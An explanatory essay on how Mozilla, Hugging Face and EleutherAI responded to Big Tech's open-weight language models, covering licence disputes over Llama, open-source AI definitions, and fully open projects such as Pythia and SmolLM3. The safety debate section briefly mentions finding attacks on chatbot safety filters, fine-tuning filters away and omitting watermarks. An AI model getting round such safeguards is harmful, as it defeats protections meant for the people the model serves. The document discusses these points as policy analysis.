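# Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI on Big Tech's open AI models

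## What can be open in an AI model, and who the three organisations are

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one piece at a time. Most people use such models over the internet, on computers that the developer controls. Since 2023, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and other large companies have also released models that anyone can download, often calling them open source. Three organisations with a longer history in open technology have responded to these releases: EleutherAI, a non-profit research group; Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts models and data; and Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser. All three welcomed the corporate models but disputed the label, some more than others, and built or backed models whose developers disclose far more. Whether the large companies' openness is a principle or a commercial strategy depends a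 good deal on how much they release.

### The parts of a model

A developer makes a language model by running training code on an enormous body of text. The code has the model predict the next word of a passage, compares the prediction with the actual word, and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to make later predictions slightly better. The trained model can run without the training text, so a developer can publish the weights and keep the text private, as most do.

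| Part | What it is | What it lets an outsider do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers a model learns in training | Run the model, fine-tune it, study its internals |
| Inference code | The program that runs the weights | Run the model as its developer does and repeat its test results |
| Training code | The program that produces the weights | See how the developer made the model; train a new one on other data |
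| Training data | The text the model learns from | Audit what went in; with the training code, rebuild the model |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Copies of the weights from partway through training | Study how abilities and faults develop |
| Documentation | Reports on the model, its data and its test scores | Judge what the model suits, largely on the developer's word |
| Licence | The legal terms | Know which of these things the law allows, and for whom |

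Anyone who has a model's weights and a little code can use the model on a private machine or fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small, specialised set of examples. The developer cannot monitor this use or take the weights back. But the weights don't let outsiders find out what data the model was trained on, so they can test how it behaves but mostly have to guess why. Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, explained to a US Senate forum in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem* that open training data lets writers check whether a model was trained on their work, and lets researchers tell whether its output is made up or drawn from the training data.

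Rebuilding a model takes nearly everything in the table, and expensive hardware besides. Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, point out that the price of specialised chips leaves much of the power with well-resourced labs even when the other parts are open. (The paper came out of a meeting that Mozilla and Columbia University held in February 2024, and its authors included Meta's Yann LeCun as well as Mozilla staff.)

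*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) is one attempt to grade openness. It sorts releases into three classes according to which of 17 parts they include. The lowest class, "Open Model", requires the model's design, final weights and basic documentation. "Open Tooling" adds the code for training and testing, and "Open Science" adds the training data and intermediate checkpoints. A release that attaches a restrictive licence to a required part gets no class, however much it discloses.

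### Why "open source" does not carry over

Programmers write software as source code, which people can read, and then convert it into a form that a machine runs. "Open source" describes licences on that code. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition* (2006) lists ten criteria. Among other things, the licence must let anyone modify the program and pass it on, and must not discriminate against any person or group or restrict use in any field, including business. The developer must also supply the source code in "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program".

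For a model, it is hard to say what that preferred form is. People who adapt a model usually start from the weights and fine-tune them, so the weights look like the source. But nobody writes the weights or can read them like code, so they also resemble a compiled program, with the training data and training code as the real source. Basdevant and colleagues leave the question open, though one of their examples favours the second view. If some of the training text turns out to be fraudulent, or a person withdraws consent for its use, there is no simple way to remove its influence from the weights. The developer may have to retrain the whole model, which a user with only the weights cannot do.

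Licensing model weights also raises a legal problem. White and colleagues argue that weights are data, whereas the MIT and Apache licences that many developers attach to them cover software. They worried that a developer could let a model spread and then demand royalties, though they noted that the law here was unclear and untested. The Linux Foundation has since written OpenMDW, a licence that covers weights, data and code together. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, includes it in his survey of current practice, the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models* (2026).

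An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, regardless of the licence terms or what else the developer withholds. A *fully open model* comes with its weights, training code and training data (or enough information to rebuild the data), under a licence that lets anyone use it for any purpose. Meta's Llama models are open-weight, EleutherAI's Pythia is fully open, and Nvidia's Nemotron models fall between the two because Nvidia releases much, but not all, of their training data.

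A model can also have an open licence without full disclosure, or the reverse. OpenAI's gpt-oss carries the permissive Apache licence, but OpenAI did not publish its training data. Lambert lists BLOOM, a community-built model from 2022, as fully open because its weights, data and code are all public, while White and colleagues call it only "source-available" because its licence restricts what people may do with it. White and colleagues are right under the definition used here, but the disagreement is real and helps explain why the Open Source Initiative wrote a separate standard for AI in 2024. Critics call it "open washing" when a company describes a product as open source even though its licence is too restrictive or parts of it are missing.

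### LLaMA and Llama 2

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (24 February 2023) announced the first Meta model covered here, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Meta licensed it for noncommercial research and would approve applicants case by case rather than open it to the public. Meta received more than 100,000 requests.

The restriction held for about a week. In early March somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, and copies spread quickly. Meta defended its approach as a balance of "responsibility and openness". In June Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led a Senate subcommittee, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask what precautions Meta had taken (U.S. Senate, 2023). They remarked that Meta described the episode as a leak even though its chief AI scientist had called open models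 key to its commercial success. The scientist's remark is early evidence for the strategy reading, but it is second-hand, because the senators neither quoted it nor gave a source. By then LLaMA was an open-weight model in practice, though most people who had it lacked Meta's permission to use it.

With Llama 2, downloading the weights became legal. On 18 July 2023 Meta (2023) announced that the model was free for research and commercial use and called it "open source". It published the weights and some starting code but kept the training data private. Microsoft was Meta's preferred partner, and Hugging Face was among the companies that offered the model from the first day.

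The terms were Meta's own, and two clauses of Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* caused most of the argument:

- **The 700-million-user clause.** A firm needed a separate licence if its products and services, together with those of its affiliates, had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before Llama 2's release. Meta could grant or refuse that licence "in its sole discretion", and until it agreed the firm had no rights to the model at all.
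- **The bar on improving other models.** Nobody could use Llama 2, or any of its output, "to improve any other large language model", apart from Llama 2 itself and models derived from it.

Neither clause is compatible with the Open Source Definition. The user threshold requires one group of firms to request an additional licence, and the other clause bars one field of use, building competing models. Meta also attached a use policy that banned many other uses, including military applications and the operation of critical infrastructure. That policy breaks the definition too, but it at least has a safety rationale.

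The two disputed clauses are harder to explain as safety measures. The threshold of 700 million users caught companies by size, whatever they meant to do with the model. Robison (2023), in *Meta’s new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, noted that Snapchat had reached 750 million monthly users that year and that forecasters expected TikTok to have 834 million. An analyst at the research firm Gartner told Robison that the clause looked like a way to keep large competitors from benefiting. Meta declined to comment. The wording supports the analyst. It counts users only in the month before release, so it would not cover a small company that later grew past the threshold, which suggests that Meta had its existing rivals in mind.

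The user threshold hardly mattered to builders, the people and organisations outside the largest companies who make, host or adapt openly released AI. Even in 2026, Hugging Face had only about 18 million users. But the ban on using Llama 2 to improve other models could affect builders, because a small lab would break the licence if it used Llama 2 to write training examples for its own model.

### The three organisations

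EleutherAI began in July 2020, when Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao set up a chat server for people who wanted to reproduce GPT-3 because OpenAI had not released it. The group published the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of training text, and then a series of models, including GPT-NeoX-20B, which was for a time the largest open-source language model in the world. It became a non-profit in early 2023 and, by its own count, now has 15 full- and part-time staff. The Decoder named its backers in 2023 as Hugging Face, the AI company Stability AI, the cloud firms CoreWeave and Lambda, the design company Canva and the former GitHub chief Nat Friedman. The Chronicle of Philanthropy later reported grants from Open Philanthropy and Omidyar Network. Much of its support has come as computing time. Analytics India Magazine reported free use of Google's chips through a research programme, and Biderman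 told the Senate forum that EleutherAI shared a major grant on the US government's largest supercomputer with two other institutes. Corporate releases give EleutherAI large models to study without having to train them, and as these releases became more common, it moved from making models towards testing and explaining them. Its head of engineering, Shiv Purohit, told The NonProfit Times that good publicity makes it easier for researchers at other labs to persuade executives to release work.

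Hugging Face is a business founded in 2016. It runs the main public site for sharing open AI, with more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets according to Nvidia, which agreed to buy the company in September 2026. Large technology firms were funding much of it well before then. In August 2023 it raised $235 million at a valuation of $4.5 billion. Latham & Watkins (2023), the law firm that advised Nvidia on the deal, lists Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Intel, IBM and Salesforce among the investors. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, also named Qualcomm's investment arm in a post reported by Verdict. The valuation was reportedly 100 times annual revenue (Fortune, 2023), which implies revenue of about $45 million, roughly a fifth of what the round raised. Revenue had reached about $150 million a year by the time of the sale, according to Estrada (2026). Part of it comes from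 cloud companies, which pay for customers that Hugging Face refers to them, according to the investor-research site Sacra. A popular corporate model brings people to the site whatever its licence says. Visitors to Llama 2's page there were asked to give Meta their contact details and accept its terms before downloading. The site hasn't insisted on clear licensing either. White and colleagues cite a count in which about 65% of its models had no licence at all. Hugging Face therefore has good reason to welcome open-weight models and little reason to reject one over how it is labelled.

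Mozilla is a foundation that owns companies, and most of its money comes from search engines, mainly Google, which pay for their place in Firefox. The audited accounts of the Mozilla Foundation and its subsidiaries show $494.9 million in royalties for 2023, down from $510.4 million in 2022, and $64.8 million from subscriptions and advertising. In its report on 2023, Mozilla blamed lower royalties from search partners for much of the browser company's fall in revenue. The foundation has far less money for its own charitable work, with $18.6 million in royalties from its companies and $7.8 million in donations and grants. Google has therefore helped to support all three organisations, as Mozilla's customer, Hugging Face's shareholder and a lender of chips to EleutherAI. Mozilla has still criticised the large companies. In March 2023 it started Mozilla.ai, a company for building trustworthy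 open-source AI tools. Its founders complained that technology giants were using AI to tighten their control of cloud computing, and Surman and Draief (2023), in *Mozilla wants to do for A.I. what it did for web browsers*, allowed those giants "only a small part" in the solution. But Mozilla.ai's tools need models that other people make. Its home page, *We’re building a future where AI works for you*, offers any-llm, which lets a developer switch between model suppliers by changing one setting, and llamafile, which packs a model whose weights have been released into a single file that runs on an ordinary computer.

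## Llama and the joint statement on openness, 2023

Many others besides Mozilla.ai needed models that other people had made. In May, MIT Technology Review traced the origins of the new free chatbots in *The open source AI boom* (2023). Hugging Face had just launched HuggingChat as an open alternative to ChatGPT. It ran on Open Assistant, a model based on Meta's LLaMA that some 13,000 volunteers had helped to train. A Stanford University team had also started from LLaMA to build Alpaca, another popular model. Most of the other newcomers used either LLaMA or something EleutherAI had published.

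Very few groups could train a large model from scratch. Stella Biderman told the magazine that most could train models with roughly 6 to 10 billion weights, far fewer than LLaMA's largest version had. EleutherAI's own largest model took three and a half months to train and would have cost about $400,000 if a cloud company had not sponsored it. Biderman expected most future work to adapt a few existing models. She thought Meta had done "a really great job" of training models and releasing them to researchers.

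Builders therefore had a lot to lose if Meta changed its mind. Joelle Pineau, the managing director of Meta AI, told MIT Technology Review that opening the code was right for the moment. She said she didn't know whether Meta would do the same for the next five years, "because AI is moving so quickly." If the risks grew, Meta would share models only with trusted academics, under agreements that stopped them from building anything.

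Pineau talked about safety and legal liability, so her remark isn't evidence of a commercial motive. But whatever the motive, builders could keep only the copies they had already downloaded and had no right to the next model. OpenAI had already shown that a company could start sharing less. It published enough about GPT-3 in 2020 for EleutherAI's founders to imitate it, but in 2023 it withheld even the size of GPT-4, citing competition as well as safety.

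### The welcome and the correction

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argued for openness before the House science committee on 22 June, two weeks after the senators' letter about the LLaMA leak. According to VentureBeat, he said that open science and open source help civil society, non-profits and academics to "counterbalance the power of big private companies".

In *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue*, Delangue (2023) took one of his main examples from a big private company, Meta. He described how University of Maryland researchers had used OPT, an earlier Meta model, to study watermarks that mark text as machine-made. He called OPT "open-source" and did not discuss its licence, but he wanted researchers to have access to training datasets as well as weights. When a congressman asked about copyright, he replied that nobody can know which protected works went into "black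 box systems", according to the hearing record of the U.S. House of Representatives. The same is true of an open-weight model whose developer keeps the training data secret, but Delangue didn't draw that conclusion.

He also recommended Responsible AI Licences, which let a developer forbid particular uses. Because they restrict use, these licences fail the Open Source Definition, as Meta's use policy does. BLOOM, which Hugging Face helped to build, came with similar restrictions. Hugging Face may not have wanted to criticise Meta for restricting use, and it was not in a good position to do so.

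When Meta released Llama 2 in July, Nathan Lambert, a research scientist at Hugging Face, told Robison that it was "not a fully open source system" but was far more open than other leading models of the previous few years. He thought the release was one of the biggest moments of the year in AI. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Robison that Meta wanted to become the default supplier, and that a capable free model would make it harder for Google and OpenAI to compete.

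In March 2024 Lambert wrote in *The koan of an open-source LLM*, on his newsletter Interconnects, that he had copied Meta in calling Llama 2 open source until Biderman "correctly called out" the mistake. He thought researchers had since become more precise about the label, but policymakers still did not see the difference clearly. He added that Meta had eventually stopped saying "open source" and was calling its models "open".

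This small exchange shows why the "open source" label was valuable. Lambert observed that a company would lose a publicity boost if it said its new model was not open source. He also doubted that any definition would catch on if Meta disliked it. He worried that open AI might be unaffordable without rich companies, so the people correcting Meta's language also needed it to keep releasing models.

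The Open Source Initiative, which had less to lose, began *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* by saying it was pleased that Meta was lowering barriers to powerful AI. It then said that Meta had confused open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions", and that it had asked Meta to correct the error. It argued that a company can't limit competitors' use of a model and also call the licence open source, but it didn't question Meta's wish to set such limits.

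It also objected to the use policy, even where the aim was safety. It argued that nobody can predict all the good uses of a technology, and that the freedom to use Linux for anything allowed engineers to put it in medical devices and aeroplanes. Meta's ban on using Llama 2 in critical infrastructure could rule out valuable work. Even a rule that users must obey the law causes trouble, because laws conflict and some are unjust.

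Meanwhile Meta collected signatures for its own statement, which said that opening the Llama models would "let everyone benefit from this technology". Julien Chaumond, Hugging Face's chief technology officer, signed it, as did executives of Databricks, which had made the open model Dolly. Nobody from Mozilla or EleutherAI is on the list, but Meta may never have asked them.

Seven signers came from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and others worked for Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Qualcomm and IBM. Those five companies, or their investment arms, also joined Hugging Face's funding round in August. Chip makers sell more chips when more people run models, so they had a reason to welcome Llama 2 whatever its licence.

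### What the joint statement left out

At the end of October 2023, Mozilla published an open letter that people on both sides of the labelling dispute could sign. It had worked on the letter with Camille François of Columbia University and timed it to appear just before the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In *ROOST*, a 2025 post about a new safety organisation, Mozilla recalled that governments and large AI labs had focused the debate there on "existential risks", meaning threats to humanity's survival, and were proposing limits on open-source AI. Other groups also disliked the summit's focus. In the *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique*, dated 1 November 2023, civil society participants called for regulation of harms that AI was already causing.

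Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* mainly argued that AI safety requires openness, transparency and broad access. The signatories called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that tight proprietary control was the only protection against large-scale harm. They also warned that hasty regulation could concentrate power in a few companies. They set out three aims: independent research into what AI can do and what harm it can cause; more public scrutiny and accountability, with tools to help regulators monitor large systems; and lower barriers for new companies and groups building responsible AI.

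Llama 2 helped somewhat with research, scrutiny and support for start-ups. Pythia was much better for research and scrutiny because its training data was public, though a start-up that wanted a capable product would probably have preferred Llama 2.

The letter does not define "open" or mention Llama, so the signatories did not have to decide whether Llama was open. They acknowledged a debate over the word but said that it "should not slow us down". They endorsed "a spectrum of approaches" and said they had different views on how developers should manage and release open-source AI.

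That wording allowed a wide range of people to sign. Biderman and Aviya Skowron signed from EleutherAI, and Chaumond and Yacine Jernite from Hugging Face. Mark Surman, the president of the Mozilla Foundation, was second on the list. Pineau signed, as did Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. So did Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative, about three months after his organisation had asked Meta to stop misusing its term. The statement eventually had 1,821 signatories.

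The critics were not giving in to Meta by signing the letter. A ban on publishing weights would have stopped EleutherAI as surely as Meta, and the signatories could oppose one together while disagreeing about which models to call open. But the letter did not require LeCun and Pineau to promise another release, more data or a better licence, and it gave Meta respectable allies in a fight over regulation. Their signatures are equally consistent with a sincere belief in openness and a commercial strategy.

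### Does public scrutiny make models safer?

The signatories conceded that people can abuse open models or deploy them badly, but said the same is true of proprietary technology. They wrote that experience had shown "time and time again" that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. The letter contains no examples. Some signatories and their colleagues gave examples elsewhere, but none quite proves the claim.

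Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023), which Surman wrote with another signatory a week after the letter, pointed out that open source had already helped people catch critical bugs in the tools that AI developers use. But those tools are ordinary software. When somebody finds a bug, the maintainers can correct a few lines and ask everyone to install the new version. A fault in a model is spread across billions of numbers. The developer can train and publish a better version, but the old copies still work, and a person who wants to exploit the fault has no reason to switch.

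In *AI Insight Forum*, a statement to the US Senate on 8 November, Surman (2023) gave a second example, in which researchers used open models to find a way of testing chatbots' safety filters and then showed that the method also worked on popular proprietary chatbots. This is good evidence that open models help people to find faults, including faults in closed models. But a company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can change it the same day. Meta could not change copies of Llama 2 that people had already downloaded, and those people could also fine-tune the filters away.

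Delangue's watermarking example has a similar weakness. The Maryland method shifts a model's word choices, as it generates text, towards a pattern that software can detect. An open model helped researchers develop this safeguard, but anyone who runs open weights privately can leave it out.

The most serious objection is that nobody can undo a release. Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, raised it at Delangue's hearing. He wanted developers to test the largest models for dangerous uses, such as making cyber or biological weapons, before publishing them, because afterwards "we're unable to take it back". Chatham House, the British policy institute, described the worry as a lack of control mechanisms in open systems. Delangue replied, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' record, that secrecy slows the United States down more than it slows China, which may be true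 but doesn't address whether a dangerous model can be recalled.

A better answer is to ask about marginal risk, which is how much an open model adds to what a malicious person could already do with a search engine or a closed chatbot. Lambert, writing in Interconnects, cited two studies that had weakened the case for restriction by early 2024. In one, Matheny's own RAND found that current AI did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack. In the other, OpenAI found that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" to people trying to create a biological threat.

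Those findings were reassuring about the models of the day, but they don't show whether stronger ones would be safe to release. A developer who learns of a danger only after publishing a model has no remedy. Even in 2024 there were exceptions. Lambert noted that a Stanford paper that played down most of the documented risks did not do so for non-consensual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material.

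Another answer is to control who gets a model. Hugging Face lets developers require people to request access before downloading one. Margaret Mitchell, its chief ethics scientist, told MIT Technology Review that she was "not an open-source evangelist" and favoured releasing models according to their risk. Restricting access can slow misuse, but LLaMA was restricted in this way and leaked after about a week.

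Biderman instead criticized closed models, telling the Senate that the filters on commercial models are "much better at making models look safe than actually be safe" and that people get round them easily. She was right that closed models are less safe than they look, but a company can withdraw a closed model or suspend an abusive user, and it can do neither with published weights. Biderman herself had spoken in May of "real potential dangers" in public release and said she was less critical of OpenAI's secrecy than people assumed.

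The statement is convincing against the view that proprietary control is the *only* safe path, but Matheny did not hold that view. He wanted tests before release, and Surman told the Senate that he could accept minimum standards of responsible release for every project, open source or not. They differed less in practice than the statement's closing line, "openness is an antidote, not a poison", suggests. How much testing to require and who should require it remained in dispute. In March 2024, Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology asked the White House and Congress to use "great caution" in regulating the publication of open models.

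The argument from scrutiny also fits Llama rather badly. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them, even if the training data stays secret. But without the data, outsiders can check much less. Meta's releases therefore carried the full risk of being irreversible, while allowing only part of the scrutiny that was supposed to justify that risk. EleutherAI allowed far more scrutiny of its models, which were smaller and less capable, and also less useful to a criminal.

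### Competition for Mozilla, research for EleutherAI

Mozilla wanted openness mostly because of concerns about market power. In Mozilla's essay, Surman and his co-author recommended combining regulation, competition policy and open source. They argued that small companies can compete only if they can get the basic building blocks of AI, much as open source had let Firefox compete on the early web. They named four organisations that were using open source to bring competition to language models: the Allen Institute for AI, EleutherAI, the French company Mistral and Mozilla.ai. They did not name Meta, which had released the best-known open-weight model.

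They also warned that companies could misuse open source "to further consolidate power", and linked to *Open for Business* (2023), which argues at length that large companies use "open" AI to entrench themselves. The paper raises the same concern as Basdevant and colleagues about who controls the costly hardware.

In the Senate, Surman said more bluntly that many actors were using talk of openness "as a facade" to advance their own interests, and that lawmakers should not let powerful companies co-opt open source. He argued that liability rules for harm caused by AI should treat a small non-profit research group differently from a large company that releases models "as part of its broader business strategy", because the small group cannot comply as easily. He also argued that responsibility should not fall only on the business that puts a model into a product, because the original developer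 is often better placed to fix faults such as bias.

Of the builders' statements in 2023, this one by Surman comes closest to calling corporate openness a strategy. He made it about a week after he and LeCun signed the joint statement. But he accused nobody by name, and he still called the large company's models "open source" in the sentence about business strategy. Mozilla's criticism was real but too vague to require a response from Meta.

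Biderman's case rested on research. She told senators that mathematicians could not use Minerva, Google's model for mathematics, because Google had not released it. EleutherAI set out to reproduce it, and when she mentioned this at a workshop, a dozen academics came up to thank her. Academics who had helped Google build a related model, Baldur, lost access to their own work when the project ended. She also complained that published test scores were unreliable, because different papers reported different results for the same model on the same test. Other researchers can resolve these discrepancies only if they can see the test code, training data and experimental set-up.

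She wanted public money to pay for some of this. She said that no American university had trained a language model with 20 billion or more weights, while five institutions in France, China and the United Arab Emirates had. More free models from Meta would not have solved that problem, because the universities needed computers and experience training models themselves. She had told MIT Technology Review that AI needs researchers "who are not financially invested in its commercial success".

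The contrast between Surman and Biderman comes partly from their forums' agendas. His was about privacy and liability, while hers, on 24 October, dealt largely with federal research funding, as FedScoop (2023) reported. They agreed on much, including the value of outside scrutiny, but the difference matters for judging Llama. From Mozilla's point of view, a free model from Meta could help small companies compete with OpenAI but could also leave them dependent on Meta. EleutherAI's main objection was that researchers could not see what had gone into the model.

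Biderman said companies were hiding essential training details, even when they released the finished models, because "openness is a liability". Publishing training data shows copyright owners what they could sue over. She said that every month she spoke to another organisation that wanted to disclose more but was afraid to, and the one thing she asked senators to remember was the need for clear copyright law. This makes Meta's silence about its data harder to interpret, since it could reflect either fear of lawsuits or a wish to protect a commercial secret. The problem has outlasted the first Llama models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers 16 notable open releases, none of which includes the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative now asks for.

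## Defining and building fully open models, 2024 to 2026

The signatories of the 2023 joint statement never defined "open." The Open Source Initiative later set a pass-or-fail standard for AI systems, while Mozilla and Columbia University proposed a scale for how open each part of a system is. Meanwhile, EleutherAI and Hugging Face released models and data that show how much a developer can disclose.

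### A threshold: the Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI, published on 28 October 2024, requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. The developer must release the weights, all the code for training and running the system, and "data information", meaning enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

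Developers of open source AI need not publish all their training data, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*. They must share any data that they may legally pass on. If the data is on public websites or for sale, they need only say where to get it. If they cannot share it, as with medical records, they must describe it in enough detail that a hospital could build a matching dataset from its own patients' records.

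The Initiative argued that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a "tiny" niche, because developers could train only on open data while proprietary rivals trained on everything. It also said that people who modify a finished model don't necessarily need the original data. That is true of fine-tuning but less true of removing a particular text from a model.

Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI staff liked the Open Source AI Definition. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI called it "a necessary step" in Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data*. Ayah Bdeir, who led AI strategy at Mozilla, said it went further on data than many "ostensibly Open Source" models do, according to ADMIN Magazine's *Open Source AI Definition Now Available* (2024). Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, posting as yjernite, called EleutherAI's Pythia probably the most straightforward example of a language model that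 meets the definition.

Volunteers tested the definition on real systems before its release. Pythia passed, as did OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, two models from the research group LLM360, and Google's T5. Llama 2 failed, along with models from Microsoft, Mistral and Elon Musk's X. BLOOM would probably have passed with a different licence.

Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025) described the definition as a "take it or leave it" approach. Much of its appeal is that it gives governments that want to fund or exempt open-source AI a yes-or-no test, but nobody administers that test. The Initiative said the volunteers' results were "not certifications of any kind" and that it would not review individual systems, so a company can still award itself the label. A company might also argue that copyright law prevents it from sharing its data, publish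 a description instead, and call the model open source. It would then disclose much more than Meta does, but outsiders still could not inspect the text.

### Llama 3 and Llama 4

The Open Source Initiative said in its 2025 statement *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* that there was no need to apply the AI definition to Llama 3. The Llama 3 licences already failed an older and easier test, the Initiative's ten rules for software, by discriminating between users and restricting fields of use. They kept the restrictions of the Llama 2 licence and added another, which shut out people in the European Union "without explanation".

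Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, has a similar exclusion. Its licence grants no rights over the multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) to anyone who lives in the EU or any company based there. The Open Source Initiative's statement came before Llama 4, but a commenter on its forum quoted the new clause and objected to it. It is hard to see how a licence that excludes developers in the EU could pass a rule against discriminating between persons or groups. The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama 4 models* noted that end users are exempt, so people in the EU can use somebody else's Llama 4 product but cannot build one. The clause has no obvious connection with safety, because a model is no more dangerous inside the EU than outside it.

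Meta has gone back and forth on calling its models "open source". Nathan Lambert thought in March 2024 that the company had dropped the term, but in July it introduced Llama 3.1 as "the next generation of our open source large language model", a phrase that Dingemanse (2024) quotes in a guide to openness. By April 2025 it was calling Llama 4 "open weight", after criticism that its models did not meet the definition of open source, according to a Euronews report on the Open Source Initiative's press page. Meta had given in to its critics on the term, but the licence was no more open than before.

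Meta may also have had a legal reason to call its models open source. The EU's AI Act exempts "open source" models from some duties, and Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, found it credible that Meta used the term partly for that reason, though he stressed that he was not a lawyer. The theory is based on timing and incentive, and no statement from Meta supports it.

### A scale: the Columbia framework

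The meeting that Mozilla and Columbia held in February 2024 led to a different approach, a framework published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2026. Mark Surman summarised it that August in Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI*. The framework treats openness as a gradient and looks separately at the data, code, weights, documentation and other parts. A developer might publish the weights but hide the data, or publish the code but say little about testing. Surman wrote that the framework deliberately prescribes no one "correct" level of openness. It also covers the system around a model, including its filters and moderation, because the same weights can be safe in one product and risky in another.

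This helps people who need something more specific than a verdict. A researcher who studies how models learn needs intermediate checkpoints, while a small company may need only the weights and a permissive licence. A regulator can ask for whichever part is relevant to a particular risk. Staff at the Open Source Initiative helped write the framework, and the organisation welcomed it in *Exploring openness in AI* as an addition to its own work.

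A scale without a pass mark also suits companies that release only weights, because they can truthfully say they are somewhere on the gradient. Columbia IGP's *Openness as Antidote* (2026) names Yann LeCun, who was at Meta when the meeting took place, as one of the co-authors. There is nothing sinister in that. The framework's vocabulary makes it easy to state exactly what Meta withholds, but its users have to make the criticism themselves.

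### Pythia, the Common Pile and SmolLM3

EleutherAI built Pythia for research, as two sets of eight models ranging from 70 million to 12 billion weights (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, *Pythia*, 2023). The team trained one set on the Pile, EleutherAI's own text collection, and the other on a copy without near-duplicates. Within each set, they trained every model on the same text in the same order. They saved each model at 154 points during training and published everything, along with a tool that shows which text a model was trained on at any step.

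This allowed experiments that are impossible with Llama. In one, the team repeated the last 7% or 21% of training from a checkpoint, with most masculine pronouns in the data changed to feminine ones. The retrained models showed less gender bias on a targeted test. Without the training data and checkpoints, an outside researcher could have measured the bias but could not have traced it to the pronouns this way. Pythia was not designed to achieve record scores, but it scored close to OPT, Meta's earlier model, at the same sizes.

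Pythia's weak point was its training data, the Pile, which contained copyrighted text and drew legal takedown notices. EleutherAI's next large project was a replacement that people could legally share. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, roughly ten times as much text as the Pile. The collection includes research papers, US government documents, patents, old books, computer code and transcripts of 1.1 million YouTube videos. EleutherAI and Hugging Face supplied many of the researchers, and the Mozilla Foundation helped pay for the work.

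The team spent much of its effort on avoiding "license laundering", which happens when somebody reposts a copyrighted work under a licence they had no right to grant. It left out several well-known collections because it did not trust their licence labels. For web pages, it searched for Creative Commons notices and then checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand, since a notice may cover only one photograph on a page. It also excluded text written by AI models. The team acknowledged that some mislabelled material probably got through.

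The Common Pile is a direct test of the Open Source Initiative's claim that open data would confine developers to a tiny niche. Kandpal and colleagues trained two models on it, both called Comma and each with 7 billion weights. They trained one on a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and the other on two trillion. The one-trillion-token model beat models of the same size and training budget, including Meta's first LLaMA, on more than half of the tests. It did well on factual knowledge and code but worse on everyday common sense, perhaps because few personal blogs and hobby sites carry open licences. The two-trillion-token model was competitive with Llama 2.

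These results are encouraging, but Comma matched Meta's models two years later and only at their smallest size. To reach two trillion tokens, the team had to repeat its selected text, training the model on some sources 16 times. Alibaba's slightly larger Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens and did better on most of the tests. Developers can therefore make a respectable small model from text that anyone may share, but the Initiative's worry still looks reasonable for the largest models.

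A month later, Hugging Face took a different approach with SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights that it trained on 11.2 trillion tokens using 384 Nvidia H100 chips for 24 days. In *SmolLM3* (2025), the company called the model "fully open" and reported that it outperformed Meta's Llama 3.2 at the same size. Hugging Face released the weights and the full recipe, including the exact proportions of web text, code and mathematics at each stage, and later released the datasets. It also completed the EU's template for describing training data and suggested that its report could serve as an example for other open-source developers.

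SmolLM3's data is public, but much of it is not openly licensed. In the first stage of training, 85% of the text came from the web, through collections such as FineWeb-Edu. Kandpal and colleagues count the parent collection, FineWeb, as unlicensed because its open licence covers the compilation and not the individual pages. Four Hugging Face researchers worked on both SmolLM3 and Kandpal's project, so the company knew the difference between public and openly licensed data, and it took the legal risk that Biderman had described to the Senate.

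SmolLM3 also depended on larger companies' models. Hugging Face lacked examples of step-by-step reasoning in some subjects, so it used Qwen3 to generate them, and it also used an Nvidia dataset containing reasoning from the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. The Llama 2 licence would have forbidden this use of Llama 2's output. A fully open model can therefore owe some of its ability to models whose training data is secret, and its developer needs the companies that make them to keep releasing models on terms that allow this use.

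### Llama 4, Pythia and SmolLM3 compared

The European Open Source AI Index, which the Dutch Research Council supports, grades models on 14 aspects of openness. The European Open Source AI Index's *Llama 4* entry and its entries for *Pythia* and *SmolLM* differ most on data and code:

| Part | Llama 4 (Meta, 2025) | Pythia (EleutherAI, 2023) | SmolLM3 (Hugging Face, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training data | Only a general description: public, licensed and Meta's own data, including Facebook and Instagram posts | Public | Public, with proportions |
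| Fine-tuning data | Secret | Public, for a chat version by the company Together Computer | Public |
| Weights | Available to people who accept Meta's licence and give personal details | Free to download | Free to download |
| Training code | None; only code for running the model | Public | Public |
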